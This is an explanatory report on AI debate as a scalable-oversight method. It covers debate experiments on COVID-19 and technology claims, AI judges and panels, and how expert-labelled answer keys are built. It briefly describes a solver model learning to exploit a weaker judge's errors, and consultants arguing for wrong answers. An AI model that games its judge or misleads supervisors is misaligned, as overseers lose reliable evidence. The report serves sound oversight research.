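# Scoring AI debate against expert consensus when oversight is meant to exceed experts

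## Why do debate studies need an answer key?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the argument and picks an answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. Debate is one of several approaches to scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as the ability to supervise models reliably even after they reach broadly human-level performance.

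Such methods are needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they can't, training produces models that merely sound truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Debate adds a second, equally capable system that wins by exposing the first one's mistakes.

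### An example debate

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a person who asks where to go on vacation and also judges the debate. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which the judge had not considered. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins.

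The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places. The exchange follows only one of many possible lines of argument. In theory, one line is enough if the debaters are strong, because Alice would have used a better objection to Bali than the passport if there were one.

Without Bob, the example becomes a consultancy, the usual comparison protocol in debate studies. A single AI, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge may question it. If Alice is the consultant, the judge hears about the passport and may never hear about the expedited service. Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline. They gave the consultant the correct answer half the time and the incorrect one the other half, so that the judge learns nothing from the fact that the consultant favours Alaska. They meant the baseline as a worst-case version of training on human feedback. It is arguably too pessimistic.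 Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) warn in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that a consultant who is wrong half the time is probably an easy baseline to beat.

Arithmetic offers the easiest illustration of how a judge could rule correctly on a question far beyond their own abilities. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge cannot count them, but Alice must also state how many lie below half a billion, which fixes her count for each half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and her opponent, Bob, says which. They split that half in the same way, and after about thirty rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

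Irving and colleagues generalise this by modelling the judge as a procedure *H* that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows only moderately with the size of the question *q*. Alone, *H* can answer the questions in the complexity class P. With one statement *x* from Alice and one reply *y* from Bob, it can answer questions of the form ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), that is, whether Alice can say something that makes the judge side with her whatever Bob replies. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play covers all of PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. They present this only as an analogy, since *H* makes no mistakes within its range and people do. For human judges, the proposal depends on the empirical claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

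### What counts as a right answer

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) hypothesise that optimal play in the debate game, which means giving the argument most convincing to a human, results in true and useful answers. The hypothesis needs an account of what a true answer is on questions that no human can answer unaided. Irving and Askell write that people fall short because they have biases, lack specialised knowledge and face some problems that take more thinking than a person can do. The right answer is then the one a person would give if their biases were pointed out in a way that helped the person avoid them, they had access to all the knowledge in the world and they could think for as long as they liked. Philosophers call this end state reflective equilibrium.

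Strictly speaking, this defines what it would mean for an AI system to do what people want, and it covers questions of value as well as fact. Irving and Askell use it with some caution, since they doubt whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people and expect that some disagreements would remain even if people reached it.

The definition does not refer to what experts believe now. Expert consensus here means the answer that a large majority of the relevant specialists accept at a given date. Those specialists have read part of the evidence in the time they had, and they may share the blind spots of their training. Their consensus is therefore an estimate of the right answer, and on many questions an excellent one. Nobody seriously expects the ideal reasoner to differ from today's oncologists on whether smoking causes lung cancer. But the consensus can differ from the ideal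 reasoner's answer where the decisive evidence does not yet exist, or where the specialists have all made the same mistake. Irving and Askell allow for both cases, writing that some questions may need deeper expertise than any human has and that experts in political forecasting may do worse than non-experts.

### Why experiments need known answers

Debate is meant for questions with no other source of truth. Irving and Askell (2019) observe that if developers had such a source, they would train models on it directly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the labels in their own experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. But without a source of truth, an experimenter cannot tell whether a debate ended in the correct verdict. So the first requirement Irving and Askell list for a debate experiment is that the true answers are known. The experimenters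 must have these answers, but the judge must not. A study therefore needs what this report calls an answer key, the set of labels that the study counts as correct.

Without an answer key, an experimenter can still count who wins, but wins measure persuasion. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made AI debaters and AI consultants steadily more persuasive, using only a judge model's approval and no correct answers. Both protocols improved by that measure. But checking against the answer key showed that judges chose the correct answer more often as debaters became more persuasive, and less often as consultants did.

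Something similar can happen during training. In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. When the solver worked alone, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell, because the solver was learning to exploit the judge's errors. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% against 72.6%, and stayed high for much longer. Training never used the reference answers, but without them the researchers would have seen approval rising when the solver worked alone and had no reason for concern.

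### Hiding a text from the judge

A study can use questions with known answers and still have a judge who doesn't know them if the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues took questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY, a dataset of reading comprehension questions on long texts. They kept hard questions, which most readers got wrong in 45 seconds and every reader got right with unlimited time. General knowledge barely helps with such questions, and in 91% of the debates the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55% on each answer. The debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debate team. Each had the whole story, defended one of two answers and could show the judge short verified quotations.

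The judge stated a probability after each round and received the score log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The first term rewards judges for reporting what they believe, and the second discourages them from prolonging the debate until the debaters have quoted most of the story.

With humans arguing, judges reached 84% accuracy in debates and 74% in consultancies, although the average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. When GPT-4 replaced the humans, debate no longer had an advantage, with judges reaching 78% accuracy in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 quoted little useful evidence, and it lied unconvincingly as a consultant.

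Khan and colleagues found a clear effect with AI debaters the following year. Their strongest setup generated sixteen versions of each argument and used the one that a second model rated most persuasive. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, 78% with consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Language-model judges reached 76%, 54% and 48% in the same conditions. These results remain among the best for debate, but they aren't a guide to present systems because the debaters ran on GPT-4-Turbo, which is long out of date.

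The key in these experiments is the answer that the question's writer marked as correct. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that when a question is ambiguous or its marked answer is wrong, the judge has to guess what the writer had in mind. When asked afterwards, their debaters called the marked answer fully arguable in 10% of cases and leaned against it in another 3%, so the team estimated that a judge could score at most about 92.5%. This is a minor problem, since anyone who doubts an answer can read the story.

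The larger limitation is that the judge's ignorance is artificial. The judge could overcome it by reading the text for half an hour, whereas a person supervising a far more capable system could not catch up by reading one document. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore ran debates on nine tasks, and on most of them the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped on tasks with a hidden text and gave little or no advantage on the others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) interpret this pattern as a sign that some of the earlier gains came from giving the judge evidence rather than from better checking of arguments.

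However, debate studies don't always need hidden texts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments and hid no source from their human judges. The judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. Consultancy brought no improvement, and weaker AI judges made no comparable gains in most settings.

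### Sandwiching

A test of deeper knowledge needs someone who has that knowledge. Bowman and colleagues describe a design called sandwiching, which they took from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Experimenters choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model, by debate or any other method, without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. Once the non-experts are convinced that they have succeeded, the experts check whether they are right. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give sound medical advice, and clinicians assess the result.

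The non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a system more capable than any human, and the experts catch the mistakes before anyone acts on them. Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version without debate, in which participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, participants scored 57% alone and 75% with the assistant, while the assistant alone scored at most 66%. Pooling the assisted participants' votes raised their score to 78%. For comparison, a committee of specialists would score an estimated 90%.

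The design requires the non-experts in its lower layer to perform worse than the model. In each of two groups of five, one participant did far better than the others without any help and also outscored the model, so the researchers left both out of the results. The experts in the upper layer must clearly outperform the model, and this condition is getting harder to meet. Elasky and colleagues note that models already rival the best humans in domains where a program can verify the answers, so human experts no longer have a clear lead there.

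The experts also limit what the test can find. Bowman and colleagues call the experts' evaluation an upper bound on the quality of supervision available to the model. In the full design, that limit can shift, since a specialist who reviews an unexpected answer might be persuaded by it. Most experiments, including Bowman and colleagues' own, replace the experts with a fixed set of labels, which stay the same even if a debater argues well for a different answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, for instance, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) scored their judges against expert-verified labels on claims about COVID-19.

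Irving and Askell had already accepted this compromise for debates between specialists. For a source of truth, they suggested a question whose answer the field agrees on. They said this gives "only approximate truth", but that it is good enough for informative experiments. One of their informal trials asked how fast a quantum computer can solve boolean satisfiability, a standard problem in computer science. The question had no proven answer, but both debaters held the same view. One defended that view, the other lied, and every judge identified the liar. The verdicts would still have counted as successes if the shared view had been wrong.

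The case for sandwiching, as Julian Michael puts it in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, is that if a protocol lifts non-experts to expert level, that is evidence that experts using the same protocol could get reliable superhuman work out of an AI system. Researchers can measure the improvement in non-experts, but the conclusion about experts is an extrapolation. Irving and Askell themselves suggest that debate amplifies a judge's weaknesses as well as strengths, which is a reason not to take that extrapolation for granted.

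Bowman and colleagues want techniques that provide sound oversight even of systems that outperform "our best experts". But if the answer key is expert consensus, then whenever the experts are wrong, a judge loses a mark for rejecting their answer and gains one for repeating it. Such a key can't measure whether a method's judgments are better than the experts'.

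## What have studies of controversial claims found?

In the reading-comprehension experiments, judges had no opinion about the questions before the debate. People who supervise an AI on publicly disputed questions usually do, so a debater might win simply by arguing for what the judge already believes. Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate still helps such judges, using claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues ran a similar test with people who held mistaken ideas about obscure technologies. Climinator is a fact-checking system in which several AI models argue about climate claims, with one playing a climate change denier.

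In the two debate studies, a judge's accuracy is an agreement score, meaning the share of verdicts that match the answer key.

### How the COVID-19 study worked

Rahman and colleagues took their claims from Check-COVID, a dataset whose labels are based on expert checks against scientific journal articles. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to assess each claim against six criteria. For example, both the true and the false answer had to sound plausible to a non-expert, and a person's beliefs about COVID-19 had to be likely to affect their first guess. The researchers then reviewed the selection by hand and kept 121 claims.

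One of the six criteria removed claims whose truth depends on the date. The instructions to GPT-4o mention case counts from specific periods and "facts that were true in 2019/2020 but may not be now". This is sensible, because nobody can fairly score a judge on a claim that was true in one year and false in another. But a model following that instruction would probably also discard claims on which the experts changed their minds during the pandemic, which are the claims on which a judge could have been right before the experts were.

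One surviving claim, that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients hospitalized with COVID-19, was the subject of a bitter public argument. Others are more obscure, such as the claims that talking can produce droplets small enough to stay in the air for eight to 14 minutes and that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus.

To find judges, the researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States, recruited through the online platform Prolific. They chose 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, defined as people who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. GPT-4o then matched each judge with up to 15 claims related to the survey questions.

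A session began with the judge marking a claim true or false and rating their confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question either of them in each round. At the end, the judge gave a new verdict and confidence rating. Consultancy sessions also had three rounds, but with a single GPT-4o as the consultant. The researchers discarded incomplete and rushed sessions, which left 448 debates and 448 consultancies of about 11 minutes each.

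The judges could not open any sources themselves. The AI advisors could cite web pages from a pool the researchers assembled for each claim, starting from the top 15 Google results. The pool contained factual sources supporting the correct answer and misinformation supporting the incorrect one. Factual sources were easy to find. To find misinformation, the researchers often had to search unreliable sites or lower-ranked results. They wanted to imitate the mix of good and bad information that people meet online, but this also gave the debater arguing for the incorrect answer worse material.

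The order of the sessions also complicates the comparison between debate and consultancy. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then kept 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges knew hardly more about the claims, since initial accuracy was 63.2% in the debate sessions and 61.4% in the consultancies. But because of their practice and the selection, they may well have been better at following an argument, which could account for some of debate's advantage over consultancy. The change in accuracy from before a debate to after it is safer evidence, although it describes a selected group.

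### How much debate helped

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points, while consultancy left it slightly lower than before.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points (p < 0.01) |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points (p < 0.01) |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (p = 0.2) |

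In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate helped both groups of judges about equally, adding 6.9 points for mainstream judges and 7.0 for sceptics. They write in their abstract that debate helped mainstream judges most, with an improvement of 15.2% against 4.7% for sceptics, but those figures are debate's lead over consultancy. The leads differ because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptics somewhat better. The difference between the leads may be due to chance. A regression that allows for repeated sessions by the same judge gave an odds ratio of 1.55, where 1 would mean no difference, and the 95% confidence interval of 0.87 to 2.74 includes 1.

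Consultancy hurt mainstream judges because they gave up correct answers too easily. When mainstream judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they were still right at the end in only 39.5% of sessions, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Perhaps people who trust scientific authorities are quicker to trust an advisor who cites sources and sounds like an expert, but the study doesn't test this.

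Among mainstream judges, 22.9% of consultancies ended with a judge moving from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debates. This gap is large, although the significance test somewhat overstates its certainty by treating every session as independent when each judge took part in several. About 15% of sessions under each protocol took a mainstream judge from wrong to right, so debate's whole lead in this group came from judges keeping correct answers that a lone consultant would have talked them out of. For sceptics, the pattern of changes did not differ significantly between the protocols.

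The same pattern appears when the judges are grouped by initial confidence. Among those who began with a rating of 70 or more and the right answer, 13.1% switched to the wrong one after a debate and 26.7% after a consultancy. Among those who were equally confident but wrong, 33.3% switched to the right answer after a debate and 41.9% after a consultancy, a difference that was not statistically significant. Debate was good at protecting correct answers, but it did not correct most of the judges who were confidently wrong.

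All these comparisons depend on how often the consultant is wrong. Combining the subgroups that Rahman and colleagues report shows that judges reached the right answer in about 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% with an incorrect one. At those rates, judges would do as well with a consultant who was right about 70% of the time as with debate, and better with a more reliable one. This supports the warning from Kenton, Siegel and colleagues that a consultant who is wrong half the time is an easy baseline to beat. That warning matters less if the aim is to guard against an AI system that may be deceiving its supervisors, because they would not know how often it was wrong.

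Debate also improved the judges' sense of how sure they should be. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence, expressed as a probability, and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debates and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancies. It is a rough measure here because some judges rated their confidence below 40 in an answer they had just picked from two. That makes no sense as a probability, so they were probably using the scale loosely. Even so, judges were clearly overconfident after consultancies.

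Two AI models rated the transcripts for persuasion tactics and found that the advisors relied mainly on conflicting evidence, which appeared in about two-thirds of debates and around half of consultancies. Emotional appeals and attempts to build rapport were rare. Consultants with the wrong answer urged critical thinking somewhat more often than those with the right answer (23% against 15% with mainstream judges).

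The version of the study published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, adds human judges on climate claims. In it, Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10% across the two subjects. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate was presumably nearer 4. That smaller lead is a reason not to treat the COVID-19 figure as typical.

### How contested were the claims?

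Before the debates, the two belief groups were almost equally accurate, with mainstream judges agreeing with the key on 64.2% of claims and sceptics on 62.0%. This is surprising because the researchers had chosen the groups for their disagreement about vaccines, masks and the origin of the virus. If the claims had divided people along the same lines, the sceptics should have scored well below the mainstream judges.

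Most of the published examples have little to do with those disagreements. Someone can think the virus came from a laboratory and have no view on how long droplets stay in the air. Trusting the experts doesn't help much either, because a person can trust them without knowing what they have found about antibodies in men. Both groups got more than a third of the claims wrong, which suggests the claims were hard for everybody and only mildly divisive.

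Differences between claims could cancel out in the averages. Sceptics may have done worse on hydroxychloroquine and better on the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, which people who already doubt masks can easily accept. The selection of judges may also have affected the results, because the researchers preferred people who gave clear and consistent answers in the survey and so could have ended up with unusually well-informed sceptics.

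The claims came from a controversial subject, but not all of them were controversial. The 7-point gain shows that debate can teach people facts about a charged topic, whichever side they are on. It is weaker evidence that debate can persuade people to give up beliefs they are committed to. On many of the claims, mainstream judges probably didn't know what the consensus was, so they didn't have to choose between it and an argument.

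Carro and colleagues connected beliefs and questions much more tightly. They wrote 100 questions, ten on each of ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. For each development they wrote a true general view and a false one, and chose questions that a person with the false view would tend to get wrong. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably also think that US policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. About half the judges in each condition began with the false view.

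The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a more recent model than GPT-4o. They argued simultaneously, with three turns of at most 100 words each, and had to stay consistent with the general view behind their assigned answer. The 507 participants were split across five conditions, including consultancy and several forms of group decision. Each person judged only one item, which avoids the problem of practice that affects the COVID-19 study.

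Before a debate, the human judges' accuracy was below chance, at 41.3%, as one would expect if false general views were leading people to false answers. Their improvement after the debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Of the 92 people who read a debate, 38 were right beforehand and 53 afterwards. Of the 80 in the consultancy group, 41 were right beforehand and 39 afterwards. The debate group started ten percentage points lower, so it had more room to improve. It finished nine points ahead, a gap that could easily arise by chance in groups this small. The study gives good evidence that debate improved on the judges' first answers, but only weak evidence that it beat consultancy.

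In another condition, participants read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same development. For example, a person might read about US policy on supersonic aircraft and then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Participants answered 58.4% of these questions correctly. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit extends to related questions, but the figure was not significantly better than guessing.

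Answers given with more confidence after the debate tended to be more accurate. People who judged debates alone or before a group discussion were correct in 61.3% of their answers. Among answers with a confidence rating of at least 75, 74.0% were correct. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left just 27.6% of the answers. A supervisor could use confidence to decide which verdicts to review, though one in four of the most confident verdicts would still be wrong.

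Carro and colleagues tested false beliefs that aren't very controversial, such as a mistaken idea about supersonic aircraft. Such a belief is easier to give up than a position on vaccines, since hardly anyone has argued about it with friends or voted on it. Rahman and colleagues tested a controversial subject, but the two camps barely differed in accuracy. Neither study shows what happens when a judge is firmly attached to a wrong answer to the question being debated. On questions with settled answers, judges were still wrong in about 30% of cases after the COVID-19 debates and 42% after the debates on technology.

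### AI models as judges

Training AI systems through debate would require other AI models to do most of the judging, because people are too slow and expensive. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges did about as well as people or better. After debates, GPT-4o scored 69.8% and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 70.7%, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. When GPT-4o was instructed to take on the age, background, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of one of the human participants, it scored 78.5% if the debaters also knew this profile and 77.3% if they did not.

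Rahman and colleagues see promise here for supervising advanced models, but the result is hard to interpret. It isn't clear why a model should become more accurate by pretending to be a particular member of the public, when half of those people believed that vaccines or masks didn't work. The profiles also didn't bring the model's verdicts closer to those of human judges. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge of the same claim 67.9% of the time without a profile and 66.1% with one. Because GPT-4o was both judge and debater, the judge was no weaker than the debaters, so this part of the study provides little evidence about supervising a more capable model.

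The researchers also tried AI judges on 184 climate claims, which they break down as 146 true and 37 false. A judge that called every claim true would have scored about 80%, so raw accuracy on this set is weak evidence of whether a judge weighed the arguments.

Carro and colleagues found mixed results with a wider range of AI judges. Their questions were obscure to the public but not to models trained on much of the internet. When assigned no beliefs, the commercial models answered between 85% and 93% of the questions correctly before reading a debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. GPT-4o and two Gemini models from Google showed no significant change. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, had the largest drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is about the accuracy expected from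 guessing.

When a judge already knows most of the answers, a debate can correct few errors and could introduce many. Carro and colleagues therefore also gave their AI judges instructions containing false general views, so that they would start out like the mistaken human participants. With these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debates to 8.1% after them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

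These low scores may reflect obedience more than gullibility. A model instructed to believe that supersonic aircraft never existed may keep giving the false answer to stay in its assigned role, even though it usually answers correctly. A person who is mistaken has no such reason to resist the evidence. The results for judges without assigned beliefs are more useful, and they give little support to the idea that debate reliably improves a weaker AI judge.

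### When judges or debaters disagree in groups

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. The best method for human judges was to decide alone after the debate and then vote. Majority voting raised the groups' accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and a version that gave more weight to confident judges raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which in the discussion groups was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after people talked it over.

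More worryingly, AI judges on panels tended to give in to the majority. Each panel had three or seven judges, with a one-judge majority holding either the true general view or the false one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion in 25.1% of cases, against 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figure for minority judges rose to 53.8%.

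In those three-judge panels without a consensus requirement, minority judges with the true general view abandoned a correct answer in 25.8% of cases, while those with the false view moved to the correct answer in 17.7%. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The correct judges switched more often even though they had reported higher confidence on average.

A judge who rejects a mistaken expert consensus is also in a correct minority, so if discussion leads such judges to give way, a panel could repeat the majority's error even after one of its members had spotted it. But the evidence is weak. When Carro and colleagues controlled for confidence, the difference between correct and mistaken minorities was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.22). The pattern also reversed in panels of different models with different profiles. In diverse panels of seven, correct minorities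 gave way in 11.1% of cases and mistaken ones in 27.8%, and discussion raised overall accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The problem may arise mostly when copies of one model check each other.

Climinator, described in *Building CLIMINATOR to Combat Misinformation in a Changing Climate*, also has AI models discuss a claim as a group, but as debaters. Several models, called advocates, each assess the claim. One is a general model of the GPT-4 type, and others are restricted to approved sources such as the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the World Meteorological Organization. Another model, the mediator, collects their verdicts and reasons. If the advocates disagree, the mediator asks for more discussion and then writes a combined verdict based on the best-supported evidence.

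This differs from debate in the usual sense because most advocates report what their sources support instead of defending an assigned answer. The exception is a contrarian advocate, which the developers added to imitate climate denial and test whether the system would hold up against misleading arguments. This advocate might question how far the sea will rise, for example, or how much people contribute to greenhouse gas emissions. The developers report that the system classified difficult climate claims better than ordinary language models did.

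The developers tested the system on claims from Climate Feedback and Skeptical Science, two websites that assess statements about climate change. According to *Automated Fact-Checking of Climate Change Claims with Large Language Models* (2024), the discussion "reliably converges towards scientific consensus" even with the contrarian taking part. This is a good result for a fact-checker, which is meant to apply what climate scientists have established and would be useless if one determined denier could sway it.

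Climinator's results are weaker evidence about debate. The contrarian argues against advocates who rely on reports written to summarise the consensus, and the mediator has to side with whoever has the best-supported evidence, so the system would probably converge on the consensus even for a claim that the reports had wrong. The developers recognise that climate reports go out of date, and they propose a future version that keeps scanning authoritative databases for new findings. Climinator's verdicts would then change once the authorities had changed theirs.

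## Where do the correct answers come from, and how often are they wrong?

A label in an answer key can be wrong because the people who made the key misreported what specialists accept, or because the specialists accept something false. A careful reader with access to the literature can correct a misreported consensus, but a mistaken consensus stays in the key until new evidence or a better argument changes the specialists' minds. The COVID-19 and climate claims in the debate experiments come from Check-COVID and CLIMATE-FEVER, which were both labeled without asking what most specialists thought about each claim.

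### A COVID-19 claim and its source

Rahman and colleagues' claim that droplets from talking can stay in the air for eight to 14 minutes probably comes from a 2020 New York Times article, which the Irish Times reprinted as *Study shows how talking can generate coronavirus droplets that linger for minutes*. The article contains the claim almost word for word.

To build the dataset in *Check-COVID*, Wang, Harwood and colleagues (2023) used a program to search six news outlets, including the New York Times and the BBC, for passages that cited a journal article on the coronavirus. An annotator then saw the news paragraph next to the abstract of the cited article, picked out or wrote a claim, and marked the sentences in the abstract that supported it.

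The droplet claim comes from a small laboratory experiment reported in *The airborne lifetime of small speech droplets* (Stadnytskyi, Bax and colleagues, 2020). Someone repeated the phrase "stay healthy" loudly for 25 seconds into a closed 226-litre box. A fan mixed the air and then stopped, and a camera counted the droplets crossing a sheet of laser light. The count fell to about 37% of its starting value in eight minutes for the brightest quarter of droplets and in 14 minutes for the rest. These times are time constants, and many droplets stayed up for longer. The abstract limits the figures to closed, stagnant air, a condition the claim omits.

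It is still reasonable to label the claim true, but the label only means that one laboratory's abstract supports a journalist's sentence. Nobody asked whether other aerosol scientists agreed, and in May 2020 many health authorities still doubted that COVID-19 spread through the air. The claim may therefore have been labeled true before expert consensus supported it.

The annotator created the false claims by writing a negation of every supported claim, such as changing "Cloth masks offer much less protection against infection than medical masks" to say that they are just as effective. Rahman and colleagues' example that "stealth transmissions" play only a minor role in the spread of COVID-19 appears to be one of these negations. The false claims in the dataset are therefore reversed versions of published findings, rather than rumours that experts examined and rejected. If a finding is wrong,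 both the original claim and its negation have the wrong label.

Rahman and colleagues say the labels come from expert verification. The annotators were eight graduate students, four from natural language processing and four from the life sciences. They knew enough to tell whether a sentence matched an abstract, but had no way to tell whether the abstract was right. Wang and colleagues could not easily calculate how often the annotators agreed, because each wrote their own claims. Instead, reviewers checked every item and sent it back until it met the requirements, and the researchers proofread the final set.

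No label in Check-COVID covers a disagreement between papers. The dataset has a third label for insufficient evidence, but the researchers produced those items by pairing a claim with an irrelevant sentence from its own abstract. They acknowledge that many other published abstracts probably bear on each claim. This hardly matters for some claims, such as Rahman and colleagues' example that the antiviral drug molnupiravir gave promising results in early studies on cells and animals, which stays true whatever later trials in patients find. The claim that men often have higher antibody levels than women is less secure, because a study of different patients could easily find the opposite.

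### A climate claim and its source

For *CLIMATE-FEVER*, Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2020) collected more than 3,000 claims that people were already making online, half from scientifically informed sources and half from climate sceptics. Climate scientists then voted on whether each claim was clear enough to check, and 1,535 passed. At this stage, the scientists did not vote on whether the claims were true.

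One of the claims that passed is that a paper by the economist Ross McKitrick and the environmental scientist Patrick Michaels concludes that the urban heat island effect, the extra warmth of cities, caused half of the global warming trend from 1980 to 2002. A program searched Wikipedia and returned the five sentences it ranked most relevant. Four people voted on whether each sentence supported the claim, refuted it or gave too little information. Four of the sentences were about the two men's careers and other work, and the voters agreed that these gave too little information. The fifth came from the Wikipedia article on urban heat islands and described the paper's conclusion. Under the dataset's rules, one supporting sentence is enough for the label "supports" if no other sentence refutes the claim.

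The label is correct because the paper does conclude this, but the claim does not mean that cities caused half the warming. The IPCC's 2007 report judged their effect on the global trend to be negligible. A judge who knew this and read the claim too quickly would answer "false" and be marked wrong.

The annotators often disagreed about whether a sentence supported a claim. Diggelmann and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The average was 0.334, and the ten batches of sentences ranged from 0.09 to 0.52. A tie counted as too little information, so in the six batches with only two voters per sentence, a single dissenting vote cancelled a piece of evidence.

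At least one of the published examples has a doubtful label. The claim that polar ice "modestly receded for several years" from 2005 is marked as refuted based on a single vote. The refuting evidence is the title of a web page, "Continued Sea Ice Decline in 2005", which seems to support the claim at least as much as contradict it. Diggelmann and colleagues list this among their subtle cases.

Another 153 claims had both supporting and refuting sentences, and the researchers kept them under the label "disputed". A claim can get this label even when climate scientists agree. One disputed claim is that carbon dioxide lagged behind rising temperatures by 200 to 1,000 years. The supporting sentence is about the ends of ice ages, and the refuting one is about recent warming. The two sentences are compatible, and the claim has both because it doesn't specify a period.

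Rahman and colleagues' climate test contained only true and false claims, so they presumably left out the 41% of CLIMATE-FEVER claims that are disputed or have too little evidence. Diggelmann and colleagues warned against treating their CLIMATE-FEVER labels as final. They wrote that evidence can at best refute a claim and that they assigned overall labels only to measure how well a baseline system performed.

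In both datasets, each label is based on either one journal abstract or a few sentences from Wikipedia. These sources usually match expert consensus, so the labels usually do too.

### How often do fact-checkers agree?

Professional fact-checkers can compare several sources and interview specialists, so their verdicts should be closer to a consensus. One way to test those verdicts is to compare them on claims that two organisations checked separately. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) summarises three such comparisons. Lim (2018) covers statements by US politicians, Lelo (2023) covers the 2022 Brazilian election, and *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) covers the websites Snopes and PolitiFact.

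| Comparison | Organisations | Claims checked by more than one | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim | PolitiFact and the Washington Post | 77 | 49 (64%) |
| Lelo | Five Brazilian organisations | 142 | 97 (68%) |
| Lee and colleagues | Snopes and PolitiFact | 749 | 521 (70%) |

These figures make the disagreement look worse than it is, because organisations use different rating scales. One may call a claim false where another calls it mostly false. After adjusting for minor differences in the ratings, Lee and colleagues found only one real conflict among the 749 claims. Some differences come from how the checkers read a claim. In one case described in the press release *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news* (2023), PolitiFact rated a claim "Mostly False" because it took "anyone" to mean "any American". Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) compared how the Washington Post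 and PolitiFact rated false and misleading statements by Donald Trump. The two never disagreed about whether a statement was true, but agreed only moderately on how deceptive it was.

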